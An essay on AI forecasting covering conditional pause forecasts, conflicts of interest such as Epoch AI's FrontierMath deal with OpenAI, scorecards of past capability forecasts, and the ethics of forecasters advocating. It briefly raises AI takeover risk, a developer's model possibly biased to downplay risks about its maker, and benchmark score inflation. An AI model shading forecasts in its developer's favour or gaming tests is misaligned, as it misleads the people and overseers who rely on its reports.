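Even a correct conditional forecast can point to the wrong policy. Suppose a pause in AI development would halve the risk of catastrophe, from 20 to 10 percent after a serious accident and from 4 to 2 percent otherwise. An accident has a 20 percent chance, and governments would pause three times in four after one but only one time in sixteen without one. Then

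- risk if governments pause: (0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 2) / 0.20 = 8 percent;
- risk if they don't: (0.05 × 20 + 0.75 × 4) / 0.80 = 5 percent.

The pause appears to raise the risk because governments mostly pause when things are already going wrong. A forecaster can fix this by giving separate figures for futures with and without an accident. Ten such yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but manageable for a machine. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing whether machines get cause and effect right using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens. Nobody knows how well skill at predicting the effects of decisions in the game would carry over to AI policy.

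The companies that build the underlying models also have a stake in many of the questions. Harford is uneasy about accurate forecasts coming from systems that the world's most powerful companies control. A developer might benefit if its model gave low odds of an accident or strict regulation, and it might produce such a model unintentionally, for instance by training it to avoid alarming people. The tilt on timelines could go either way, since an early date attracts both investors and regulators.

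Accuracy contests are poor at detecting bias in a bot's forecasts about its own developer. In the spring contest, losing 20 points on each of five questions about its developer would have lowered a bot's average over 297 questions by about a third of a point, while the margin of error for the best in-house bot was about four points. A direct test would be easy to run on the same data. Metaculus gave the same prompt to 65 bots that used models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others, and one question was whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public. Researchers could compare how each company's models forecast that company and its rivals, then swap the names in the questions to see whether the answers change.

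## Do forecasters err in the direction of their interests?

Researchers can test a bot for bias by swapping the company names in its questions, but people would notice the swap. The next best way to test people is to check their past forecasts. All forecasters make mistakes, but if their interests influence their forecasts, the mistakes should tend to help their cause, employer or investments.

Forecasters sometimes all err in the same direction, so it helps to compare their forecasts on the same question. Suppose an AI system scores 80 percent on a test. A company leader had predicted 70, a group campaigning for regulation 60, and an economist with nothing at stake 50. All three forecasts were too low, but the leader's was 20 points above the economist's. The leader may have been exaggerating to promote the product, or may have known more about it. When progress is unusually fast, even someone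 who always exaggerates will look well informed.

### Who gains from which mistake?

The table lists the mistakes that would help each group. Having an interest doesn't mean that anyone has acted on it.

| Group | Interest | Helpful date for AGI | Helpful risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Raising money, hiring | Early | Low, or high but manageable |
| Safety groups | Regulation, donations | Early | High |
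| Well-known sceptics | A reputation for seeing through hype | Late | Low |
| Funders of both forecasting and safety work | Proof that past grants were wise | Early | High |
| Forecasters who own AI shares | Share prices | Early | Low |

Company leaders and safety campaigners often want different things from governments, but both benefit from forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon, because such forecasts push investors and legislators to act quickly. If both groups predict dates that are too early, the error doesn't show whether salesmanship or campaigning caused it. The two groups' risk estimates would be easier to tell apart, but no event has tested them.

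A single person can also have conflicting interests. Some donors to AI safety hold stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. They would gain if people believed that powerful AI was coming soon, but a pause would probably cost them money.

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is the main funder that supports both AI risk forecasting and AI safety groups that want regulation. It has paid for AI Impacts' surveys and the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. Such a funder can shape the field without asking anyone for alarming results, since people who think AI is harmless have less reason to apply. But the adversarial collaboration also gave 11 sceptics time and money to argue against the funder's concerns, which a funder that wanted only alarming results wouldn't have supported.

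### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI progress, has had the most closely examined conflict of interest in AI forecasting. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished maths problems. The best models at the time could solve about 2 percent of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 percent. The same day, Epoch added a line to its FrontierMath paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

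In January 2025, a contractor complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that many of the people who worked on the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Epoch had told them not to email about the problems or write them up with shared online tools, in case the answers leaked. Meyer (2025) covered the dispute for *Fortune* in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

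Epoch AI then set out the facts in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 core problems and owned them. It could see the questions and solutions, except for an unfinished set of 50, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models, but couldn't share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. It had also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, and though it asked before the November launch, it got an answer only shortly before the o3 announcement. Sarma and colleagues date the disclosure of both the funding and the access to that announcement, but Epoch concedes that it didn't explain the access until January.

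Epoch's accounts of what it could tell the mathematicians don't quite match. In its official statement, Epoch maintains that the contract allowed it to tell them an AI company was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, then its associate director, had written under the contractor's post that the contract "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing the funding source. Both could be true if Epoch could mention a sponsor but not name it. Besiroglu also wrote that Epoch had told some of the mathematicians about the sponsor, though not systematically, and that it should have made being open with them a condition of the deal.

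The arrangement could have distorted forecasts. If OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems, the jump from 2 to 25 percent would have exaggerated progress, and forecasters who relied on it would have moved their dates too early. That would have benefited OpenAI, which was raising billions. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Commenters pointed out that OpenAI could also run the test on many small experimental models and keep the methods that scored best, which could raise scores and speed up development without training on the answers. Some thought this betrayed contributors who believed they were building a warning system.

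Epoch's lead mathematician thought OpenAI's score was genuine, but wouldn't vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10 percent. The gap doesn't prove cheating, because OpenAI had released a different version from the one it tested in December, and had used more computing power for its own test. Epoch also published the result even though it was embarrassing to the company that had paid for the benchmark, which counts in Epoch's favour. Later models did much better, and by Epoch's count the best score had reached 40.7 percent by the end of 2025, so forecasters who took the December jump seriously weren't misled for long.

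### The departures to Mechanize

In April 2025, Besiroglu and several colleagues founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy by making training data and simulated workplaces. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a "traitor" (Fortune). Critics who had regarded Epoch as a watchdog saw its staff using what they had learned there to speed up AI.

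The Mechanize founders' forecasts don't fit the usual account of how interests bias forecasters. One founder expected AGI to take another 30 to 40 years, which is an odd thing for an automation start-up to tell investors if it only wanted to excite them. But a distant date also makes working on automation now seem less reckless. A critic can find an interest to match almost any error, which is a serious weakness of testing whether forecasters err in the direction of their interests.

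Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, replied to both controversies in *What is Epoch?* (2025). He admitted that Epoch had disclosed OpenAI's funding only to contributors who asked about it. He promised that Epoch would keep ownership of future benchmarks, offer all AI companies access on equal terms, and name the funders before release. He also pointed out that another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety.

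Sevilla also wrote that Epoch was "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI is good for society, and that it would take on projects that speed AI up or slow it down, provided their main purpose was public understanding. He therefore claims that Epoch reports honestly and is neutral on policy, but not that its work has a neutral effect. He has said that he himself supports faster development on balance and isn't very worried about a violent AI takeover.

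Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists about $47.8 million from Coefficient Giving since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The $47.8 million is roughly 96 percent of the donations for which the page gives an amount. The page also lists paid work for OpenAI in 2026, including an audit of FrontierMath's data, and contracts with Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Having several AI companies as customers makes Epoch less dependent on any one of them, but they all benefit if AI progress looks fast.

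Epoch also keeps part of its money in AI and semiconductor shares because it expects them to do well in the futures where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but it gives Epoch a small financial stake in the trend it measures. In January 2025, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a much larger AI investor, gave Epoch $200,000 for a new benchmark. Nobody has shown that any of this money changed a published number.

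### Sacks against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture usually means that a company gets rules written in its favour. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, described his fear of the systems that companies like his were building. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a rush of state AI laws that he thought were damaging start-ups.

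Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among the company's most important customers. SB 53, the California safety law that Anthropic had backed, exempts developers with annual revenue under $500 million from its main requirements. Amodei added that Anthropic would prefer a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws.

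This answers the complaint about start-ups better than the charge of self-interest. A large developer with plenty of safety staff could still gain from rules that its large rivals find harder to meet, and a reputation for caution presumably helps it sell AI to banks and hospitals. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had interests of his own, since start-up investors tend to profit from lighter rules.

Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on AI accidents in 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed, so he didn't invent the concern to protect its business. Warnings can also hurt that business, because officials who believe that AI is dangerous may act against the company that warned them. The government has already taken Anthropic's best models off the market once. Anthropic's leaders could still have exaggerated their estimates somewhat since 2016. But Sacks offered only a motive for exaggeration,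 and no evidence that they privately believed the danger was smaller than they said.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of what AI could do from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which Todd joined in August 2025.

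| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes four times in five | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
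| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| A famous unsolved maths problem | AI researchers in 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the public made the largest errors, although they had the least to gain. This is the opposite of what we would expect if interests were the main cause of error. Inexperience with AI and the habit of assuming that little will change seem to have caused more error than self-interest.

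Todd has a plainer explanation for his own slow forecasts. On many tests, progress follows a curve on which going from 2 to 4 percent takes about as long as going from 10 to 20. He had often added percentage points when he should have multiplied the score. He also couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one.

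This second reason also weakens the scorecard as evidence. If six forecasts all depend on whether the faster trend continues, getting all six wrong in the same direction is closer to one mistake than to six. If progress had slowed for a few years, the superforecasters might have looked more accurate than the company leaders.

Todd also published in October 2026, when only one of the six forecasts in the table, the one about work tasks, had reached its deadline. A forecast that is too low can be proven wrong before its deadline, but one that is too high can't, so a count made partway through the year overstates the share of forecasts that were too low. Todd does mention one of his own forecasts that may prove too high, $225 billion in yearly revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026. This bias can't explain misses as large as 32 percent against 94, though it may explain some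 of the closer ones.

A survey with a fixed deadline at the end of 2025 gives a milder picture. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, 40 percent, was almost exactly right. The median for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, was 60 percent, and the best model reached 72.6 percent. The median was badly off only for Cybench, which tests hacking skills, where the forecast was 62 percent and the actual result was 82 percent. The forecasts for OSWorld and Cybench were both too low, but the survey does not show that forecasters failed overall.

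Forecasters haven't always erred in the same direction either. According to Open Philanthropy, forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the volume of AI research and, to a lesser extent, AI's economic effects. Most LEAP forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

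Todd has a stake in the conclusion. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on AI risk. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of repeating company hype. He says about half of his shares in 2024 were in AI companies. A finding that nearly everyone underestimated the pace of AI progress suits all of these interests. He does report his own misses, including a forecast that AI had a 7 percent chance of solving a major open maths problem by the end of 2027. But admitting to excessive caution was probably easy for someone accused of hype.

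### Company leaders and their critics

Among forecasters, company leaders err most clearly in the direction of their interests. Todd calls them only a little too optimistic, and suggests that anything they promise in six months will take six to 18. That description seems generous, since by his own estimate their projects could take three times as long as promised.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, grades them more harshly. By September it had settled five well-known forecasts and judged four of them misses. Three of the misses came from heads of AI companies, and all three were too early. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code in 2025, Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of it. The site counts a forecast that comes true a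 year late as a miss, while Todd would count it as a modest error. The site also looks for the loudest predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme.

Some bold forecasts can't be judged yet. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei's forecast of systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, which has a year left.

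The scores that companies report for their own models also lean in the companies' favor. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which outside testers often got much lower scores than the developers had announced. They also describe how Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in a public ranking, rather than the version people could download.

The leaders may have believed every date they gave. People who run ambitious projects often underestimate how long the work will take, even when they have no investors to impress. To show that the public dates were a sales pitch, someone would need to find later dates in the companies' private plans.

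Fortune (2025) reported in March that many researchers dismissed the leaders' claims about AGI as marketing. They were right to be suspicious of the motive, but researchers as a group turned out to have underestimated how fast AI would progress. Sceptics can also have a reputation at stake. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and an investor in AI, predicted that AI would make great advances in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called this "pure fantasy", but Schmidt's forecast was correct even though it suited his investments.

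The AI Futures Project wanted people to take fast progress seriously, and progress has been somewhat slower than in its scenario, *AI 2027*. But the group underestimated AI companies' revenue. *AI 2027* gave the largest AI company revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

### A pilot on faster AI research

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast. They measured progress by growth in "effective compute", the computing power developers would have needed to build a newer model with an older model's methods. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. This is a demanding standard because growth compounds. If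 effective compute had grown tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year to meet it.

The experts' median forecast was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. When told to assume that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the two groups nearly agreed, at 20.5 and 18 percent.

METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but the estimate covers one company and may use a different baseline, so it doesn't settle the question. The two-year period must begin by the start of 2027. If the pace is double the old rate by then and rises steadily, it will have to reach four times the old rate by the end of 2028 to average three times that rate. That no longer looks far-fetched, so 8 percent now seems too low, and 20 percent may also be too low.

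METR had an interest in the pilot's results because it builds tests of AI's research ability. It would have welcomed the finding that AI success on month-long projects would bring the two groups' views closer together. But METR also published the finding that AI beating humans on RE-Bench, METR's own set of day-long research tasks, would give forecasters very little information, partly because many already expected it by 2027.

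The two groups still disagreed about what faster progress would do to the world. The pilot asked about four extreme events, such as a year in which global energy use doubled or halved. The superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5 percent, and the experts' were all above 18 percent. Both groups raised their estimates by a similar proportion when they assumed a threefold acceleration, so the gap hardly narrowed. METR treats the results as only suggestive because there were so few participants and their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

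### Risk estimates have no score yet

A forecaster who was right about maths tests and revenue may know a lot about AI systems, but the chance of extinction also depends on whether those systems would act against people, whether anyone would notice in time, and what governments would do. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters who are well calibrated on short-term, precise questions may not be on long-term, vague ones. They also cite an analysis of 95 old predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts.

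Waiting a few years won't do much to show which side of the adversarial collaboration is right. If each side spread its estimate of catastrophe by 2100 (20 and 0.1 percent) evenly over the years, ten years without a catastrophe would raise the odds that the sceptics are right by only about 3 percent. Paul Christiano's near-even odds of a takeover are easier to test because they cover only three years. If the labs took no proactive steps and no takeover happened in that time, the odds favouring a sceptic who had said zero would roughly double.

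The scorecards can't show whether safety groups exaggerate danger or companies play it down. They are most useful against people who dismiss a risk estimate by claiming that AI will never be very capable, since several claims of that kind have already proved wrong.

### Politics is harder to predict than technology

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that even the best AI forecasters built their reputations on the easier half of the problem. The main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo correctly foresaw chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and AI agents, and he was about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024. But he expected a surge of AI propaganda, an internet split into ideological camps, and chatbots that changed people's political opinions, and these mostly didn't happen. *AI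 2027* has a similar weakness. It predicted that China would merge its AI efforts by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

All of these misses overstated how dangerous or dramatic the world would become, as you would expect from a worried forecaster. They come closer to evidence of an alarmist lean than anything in the capability scores. But scenarios describe events, and hardly anyone writes a paragraph predicting that propaganda will stay about the same. A scenario's political mistakes will therefore nearly always be events that didn't happen, whatever its author wants. These examples also come from one forecaster and his colleagues, too few to establish a pattern.

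Nardo also thinks forecasts are becoming less precise. *What 2026 Looks Like* gave one picture of the world five years ahead, while the AI Futures Project now gives broad ranges of dates, with separate ranges depending on whether the labs coordinate. This may be an improvement, since a single confident picture was never justified. But the political half of the question remains open, because the group's models take governments' response as given rather than predicting it.

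The questions on Nardo's list include whether the United States and China will negotiate or race, how the public will react to an AI accident, and who most influences Trump's thinking on AI. Extrapolating a trend won't answer any of them. Anyone who forecasts the effects of a pause has to answer at least the first, because those effects probably depend heavily on whether China joins.

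## Should a forecaster who sees danger also argue for action?

Forecasting what a pause in AI development would do is close to recommending or opposing one, and the AI Futures Project and Paul Christiano have gone on to call for a pause. Some think forecasters should leave such recommendations to other people. Others think that seeing a danger creates a duty to argue for preventing it, and a few would even let forecasters exaggerate.

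### The case for stopping at the forecast

The idea behind separating forecasting from advocacy is what philosophers of science call the value-free ideal. Under this ideal, moral and political values may influence what scientists study and how society uses the results, but they shouldn't affect what scientists conclude.

The main argument for forecasters staying neutral on policy is democratic. Suppose two voters both accept that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and that a pause in its development would halve that chance. One is dying of a disease that AI might help to cure, and the other has small children. They may well disagree about a pause, and a forecaster knows nothing that would prove either of them wrong.

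*The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat* (Post and Bienzeisler, 2024) raises a practical concern that if experts present a policy as though it followed directly from the evidence, citizens who dislike the policy will direct their anger at the science. The paper cites a study in which Republicans were more sceptical of climate change when it was paired with government regulation than with free-market policies. People who hate the idea of a pause in AI development may likewise start to doubt the risk estimate.

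The political scientist Roger Pielke described four roles for experts in *The Honest Broker* (2007). Take a senator who is considering a licensing law for AI. A "pure scientist" publishes research on AI trends and takes no interest in the law. A "science arbiter" answers the senator's factual questions. An "issue advocate" argues for or against licensing. An "honest broker" sets out licensing, legal liability, voluntary standards, a pause and doing nothing, and explains what each would probably achieve.

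Pielke objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which an expert pushes a policy while claiming only to report the science, but not to open advocacy. "Our forecast shows that we must pause" is an example of stealth advocacy, because that conclusion also depends on a judgement about what a pause is worth.

### How sure is sure enough?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't keep values out of their conclusions. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. He thought we should demand far more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers now call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

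Consider a forecaster deciding whether to announce that AGI will arrive by 2030. Let p be the probability that it will, F the harm done by a false alarm and M the harm done by a missed warning. Announcing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and staying quiet has an expected cost of pM. The announcement is the better choice when

p > F / (F + M).

If a missed warning is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the forecaster should speak up when the probability of danger is above 10 percent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. At a probability of 30 percent, the forecaster can't decide whether to speak up without judging how bad each mistake would be.

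Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can publish a probability, such as 30 percent, and let other people apply their own thresholds for acting. A defence ministry that considers a missed warning much worse than a false alarm will act at 10 percent, while a pension fund that considers them equally bad will wait for 50. Jeffrey added that a scientist couldn't set one correct threshold, since the same hypothesis bears on many decisions in which mistakes have different consequences.

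Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 30 percent still accepts a hypothesis, that the probability is 30 percent. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief isn't the same as accepting a hypothesis about it. That seems right, but it helps a forecaster who already has a probability more than one who is still trying to arrive at one.

In 2000, Heather Douglas found value judgements in that earlier work. One of her cases was research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists examining slides of rat liver had to decide how to classify the borderline ones. Counting them as cancer would raise more false alarms, but not counting them would miss more real tumours. That choice affects any probability later calculated from the slides.

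AI forecasters have to make many choices that the evidence doesn't settle, such as how much weight to give conflicting models. Suppose one model extends recent trends and gives AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2030, while another allows for bottlenecks and gives it 10 percent. Weighting them equally gives a combined forecast of 30 percent. Putting four fifths of the weight on the first model gives 42 percent, and putting four fifths on the second gives 18 percent. A forecaster who dreads a missed warning may be drawn to the weighting that gives 42 percent.

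Gregor Betz defended the value-free ideal in 2013 by proposing that scientists hedge their claims until the claims are beyond reasonable doubt. Here the forecaster would say "18 to 42 percent, depending on how far you trust the trend". The ministry and the pension fund can both decide using this range, because the ministry's threshold is below it and the pension fund's is above it. Only readers with a threshold between 18 and 42 percent still need somebody to choose the weights.

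Hedging can go too far, though. If the forecaster adds a third model that gives 2 percent and lets readers weight the models however they like, the range runs from 2 to 50 percent, and the ministry no longer learns anything from it.

### What survives full publication

A forecaster who publishes the whole distribution, with every model, weight and line of code, avoids most of Rudner's problem, because readers don't have to accept the forecaster's idea of "soon". But somebody still has to choose which figure goes in the headline. The same distribution might support "a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2027", "a 30 percent chance by 2030" and "even odds by 2036". All three are true, and choosing between them means deciding which readers matter most. An emergency planner needs to know the chance of an early arrival, while somebody planning a career may care more about the median.

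Forecasters also choose how to define the milestone they predict. One who fears runaway AI research will ask when AI can replace AI researchers, and one who fears unemployment will ask when it can replace all other workers. Publishing both dates helps. Neither choice does much damage if readers can easily find the alternatives. They couldn't easily do so when *AI 2027* put its authors' medians in a footnote.

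Readers can't easily correct for uneven checking. Suppose 40 percent of draft timeline models contain a bug, which is as likely to make the date three years too early as three years too late. Checking always finds the bug, but a worried forecaster checks only the models that give late dates. The forecaster therefore fixes all the late bugs, while the early ones survive in 20 percent of models. Published dates will be 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 years too early on average, or about seven months, even though the forecaster sincerely believes them all. The one-way corrections to the model behind *AI 2027* would fit this pattern, but they can't prove it.

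Douglas thinks values must never serve as a reason to believe a conclusion, but she allows them an "indirect" role in deciding how much evidence to demand. Her theory seems to let forecasters check reassuring results more carefully because a missed warning would be the worse mistake. But the ministry's 10 percent threshold already accounts for how bad a missed warning would be, so when the ministry applies it to the result, it counts that harm twice. Forecasters who follow Jeffrey and leave the threshold to their readers should therefore check early and late dates equally carefully.

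### The duty to warn

Messling, Lu and van Eck interviewed 47 climate scientists for *Advocacy* and found that some regarded warning the public as their duty, while others feared for the impartiality of science. A duty to warn is easy to defend for AI, because silence is hard to excuse when a forecaster has good reason to expect a catastrophe and speaking has few drawbacks.

But a forecaster can have a duty to warn without having a duty to campaign. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. Those steps might include telling the victim or the police, but the ruling doesn't require the therapist to lobby for policies such as gun control.

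To justify a call for a pause, a forecaster has to show that the risk is serious, that a pause would reduce it, and that the reduction is worth what people would give up. The first two are forecasts. A forecaster who says "The risk is 20 percent without a pause and 10 percent with one" gives a government most of what an advocate knows without recommending anything. The third depends on how much people value things like earlier cures and economic growth, and forecasters have no special expertise in that.

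Sometimes hardly anyone disputes the third step. Pielke gives the example of a group of people who see a tornado coming. They all want to live, so once somebody tells them where it is heading, there is nothing left to debate. He contrasts this with abortion, where no amount of information would settle the argument.

Whether AI is more like the tornado depends on the forecast. If Christiano's near-even odds of a takeover are right, nearly everybody would want the labs to do something, and his call for a pause sounds like shouting "get to the basement", though people could still doubt that a pause would work. To someone who puts the risk at 1 percent by 2100, the same call sounds like ordinary politics. So people who disagree about the forecast will also disagree about whether the forecaster has overstepped, and there may be no neutral way to settle that.

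Keeping quiet about one's own view can also mislead people. A patient who has heard all the options will often ask what the doctor would do, and a doctor who privately thinks that only surgery will work shouldn't feign indifference. Similarly, a forecaster who favours a pause can at least say so when asked, so that readers know what bias to look for in the forecast.

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US thinks more forecasting is mostly a distraction. In her view, people have known for at least two years that the risk of an AI catastrophe is too high and too close, and a pause makes sense whether powerful AI arrives early or late. She complains that people abandon good projects because the benefits might not peak until 2029, then lose months looking for something faster. She wants them to talk less about timelines and call their representatives.

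Part of this is a sound point about the value of information. If you favour a pause whenever the risk exceeds 5 percent, and every credible estimate lies between 10 and 60, a new estimate in that range can't change your mind, but it could easily change the mind of a legislator whose threshold is 30 percent. People who disagreed with Elmore similarly argued that most of those with power over AI aren't yet convinced, and that careful forecasts have helped to get governments' attention. Dates also matter, because stopping now would give up much more if the danger was going to arrive in 2060 than in 2028.

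Even if Elmore is right that the evidence is already sufficient, it isn't obvious that forecasters should become campaigners. The pause movement would gain a few more advocates, but some forecasters whom sceptics trust might lose that trust. How much the movement would lose depends on how advocacy affects trust.

### Shading the number

In a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine, the climatologist Stephen Schneider made a famous statement about exaggeration that people usually misquote. He said scientists face a "double ethical bind" because they owe the public the whole truth with all its caveats but also want to make the world better, which requires media coverage. So, he said, they have to offer scary scenarios and "make little mention of any doubts". He said each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both."

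In 1996 the economist Julian Simon, writing in the physicists' newspaper *APS News*, falsely accused Schneider of saying that scientists should consider "stretching the truth". In his reply, Schneider (1996) complained that critics nearly always dropped his last sentence. He had been objecting to a media system that leaves no time for caveats, and he rejected the idea that the end justifies the means. He recommended using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and writing at different lengths, from short articles to books, so that curious readers could find the doubts. He also wanted scientists to say which of their probabilities were subjective, and to warn audiences that "what to do" is a value choice, unlike "what are the odds".

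Schneider's defence is fair, though the original wording made leaving out doubts sound necessary. His advice suits AI forecasters well, since nearly all their probabilities are subjective. But longer writings are a safeguard only if the short version is accurate by itself, because most people will read nothing else.

Some would go further than Schneider and defend overstating a risk that people neglect. One argument is that the public discounts unfamiliar dangers. If readers halve whatever they hear, a forecaster who believes the risk is 20 percent must publish 40 for them to end up at 20. This might work once, but when readers notice, they will halve the number again, as the basketball players did with their coaches' predictions. They will also discount forecasters who don't exaggerate, and take an honest estimate of 20 percent to mean 10 or 5.

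The government's threshold for acting already reflects how much worse a missed catastrophe is than a false alarm. Some argue that forecasters should also err on the high side for this reason, but that would count the difference twice. Suppose the government acts at 10 percent because it considers a missed warning nine times as bad as a false alarm. If a forecaster doubles each estimate to be safe, publishing 12 percent when the true estimate is 6, the government will act whenever the true estimate is above 5 percent. That threshold is correct for someone who considers a missed warning 19 times as bad, so the forecaster has secretly replaced the government's values with the forecaster's own. An honest forecaster who thinks the government's threshold is too high would publish 6 percent and argue for lowering the threshold.

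A better argument for giving early dates extra attention is that people have to prepare now if AGI arrives in 2028, but can prepare later if it arrives in 2045. A scenario about an early date can therefore be useful even if that date is unlikely. This justifies writing the scenario, provided the probability is on the cover, but it doesn't justify raising the probability.

### Crying wolf

Tornado warnings provide the best data on the harm false alarms do. About three quarters of American warnings used to be false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed more people in places where the share of false alarms had been higher. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths, presumably because fewer people took shelter.

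Forecasters can limit this damage by publishing probabilities, because people who hear "30 percent" have less reason to feel misled when nothing happens. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), participants used forecasts to decide whether to treat roads against ice. They trusted the advice less when it included many false alarms. Slightly reducing false alarms hardly helped, but adding the probability of freezing led to better decisions.

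Unlike the claims in both of those cases, AI warnings take years to prove wrong. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a mid-2025 post on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI risk, proposes a deadline. If the situation in 2028 feels basically as it did in 2025, the post argues, the community should pause and seriously reconsider its focus on doom. The post compares this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if it falls below a set price.

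The post mainly objects to two decades of frightening people into action. It argues that fear makes sense in a burning house, but in a house sinking into quicksand over decades, it only exhausts the people trapped inside. It says that fear has also encouraged deceit and contempt for outsiders, and that efforts to reduce the risk may have sped up AI development. It suggests that some of the dread may come from old personal pain, though it notes that this would be hard to disprove.

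The post also recognises that forecasts can be self-defeating. If 2027 passes without disaster, believers could argue that *AI 2027* prevented one by going viral, and carry on as before. It therefore asks people to say in advance what they would expect to see if the warning worked and what they would expect if it was wrong.

The first reply was that 2028 was the wrong year, because most people with fairly short timelines expected AGI between 2032 and 2037. That was a strong objection at the time. If a worried forecaster gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving by January 2028 and a sceptic gives it 1 percent, its failure to arrive by then multiplies the odds in the sceptic's favour by 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24. A reader who started out undecided between them would become only 55 percent confident that the sceptic was right.

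The objection is weaker now. Suppose the AI Futures Project, in line with its latest medians, gives a superhuman AI researcher a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and a sceptic gives it 5 percent. If none arrives by then, and there has been no slowdown, the odds in the sceptic's favour would be multiplied by 1.9, and a reader who had been undecided between the two would move to about 66 percent confidence in the sceptic. If METR is right about the speed-up at Anthropic, though, January 2028 is unlikely to feel much like the middle of 2025, so the specific forecast is a better trigger for reconsidering than that feeling.

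### What advocacy does to trust

John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed more than 1,200 American adults a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson. The post had six versions, ranging from a plain report of carbon dioxide levels to a call for a specific policy. The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, by one of the researchers, reports that people found Wilson about as credible when he urged action in general, and even when he called for cuts to emissions from coal plants. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and then "only slightly", according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*.

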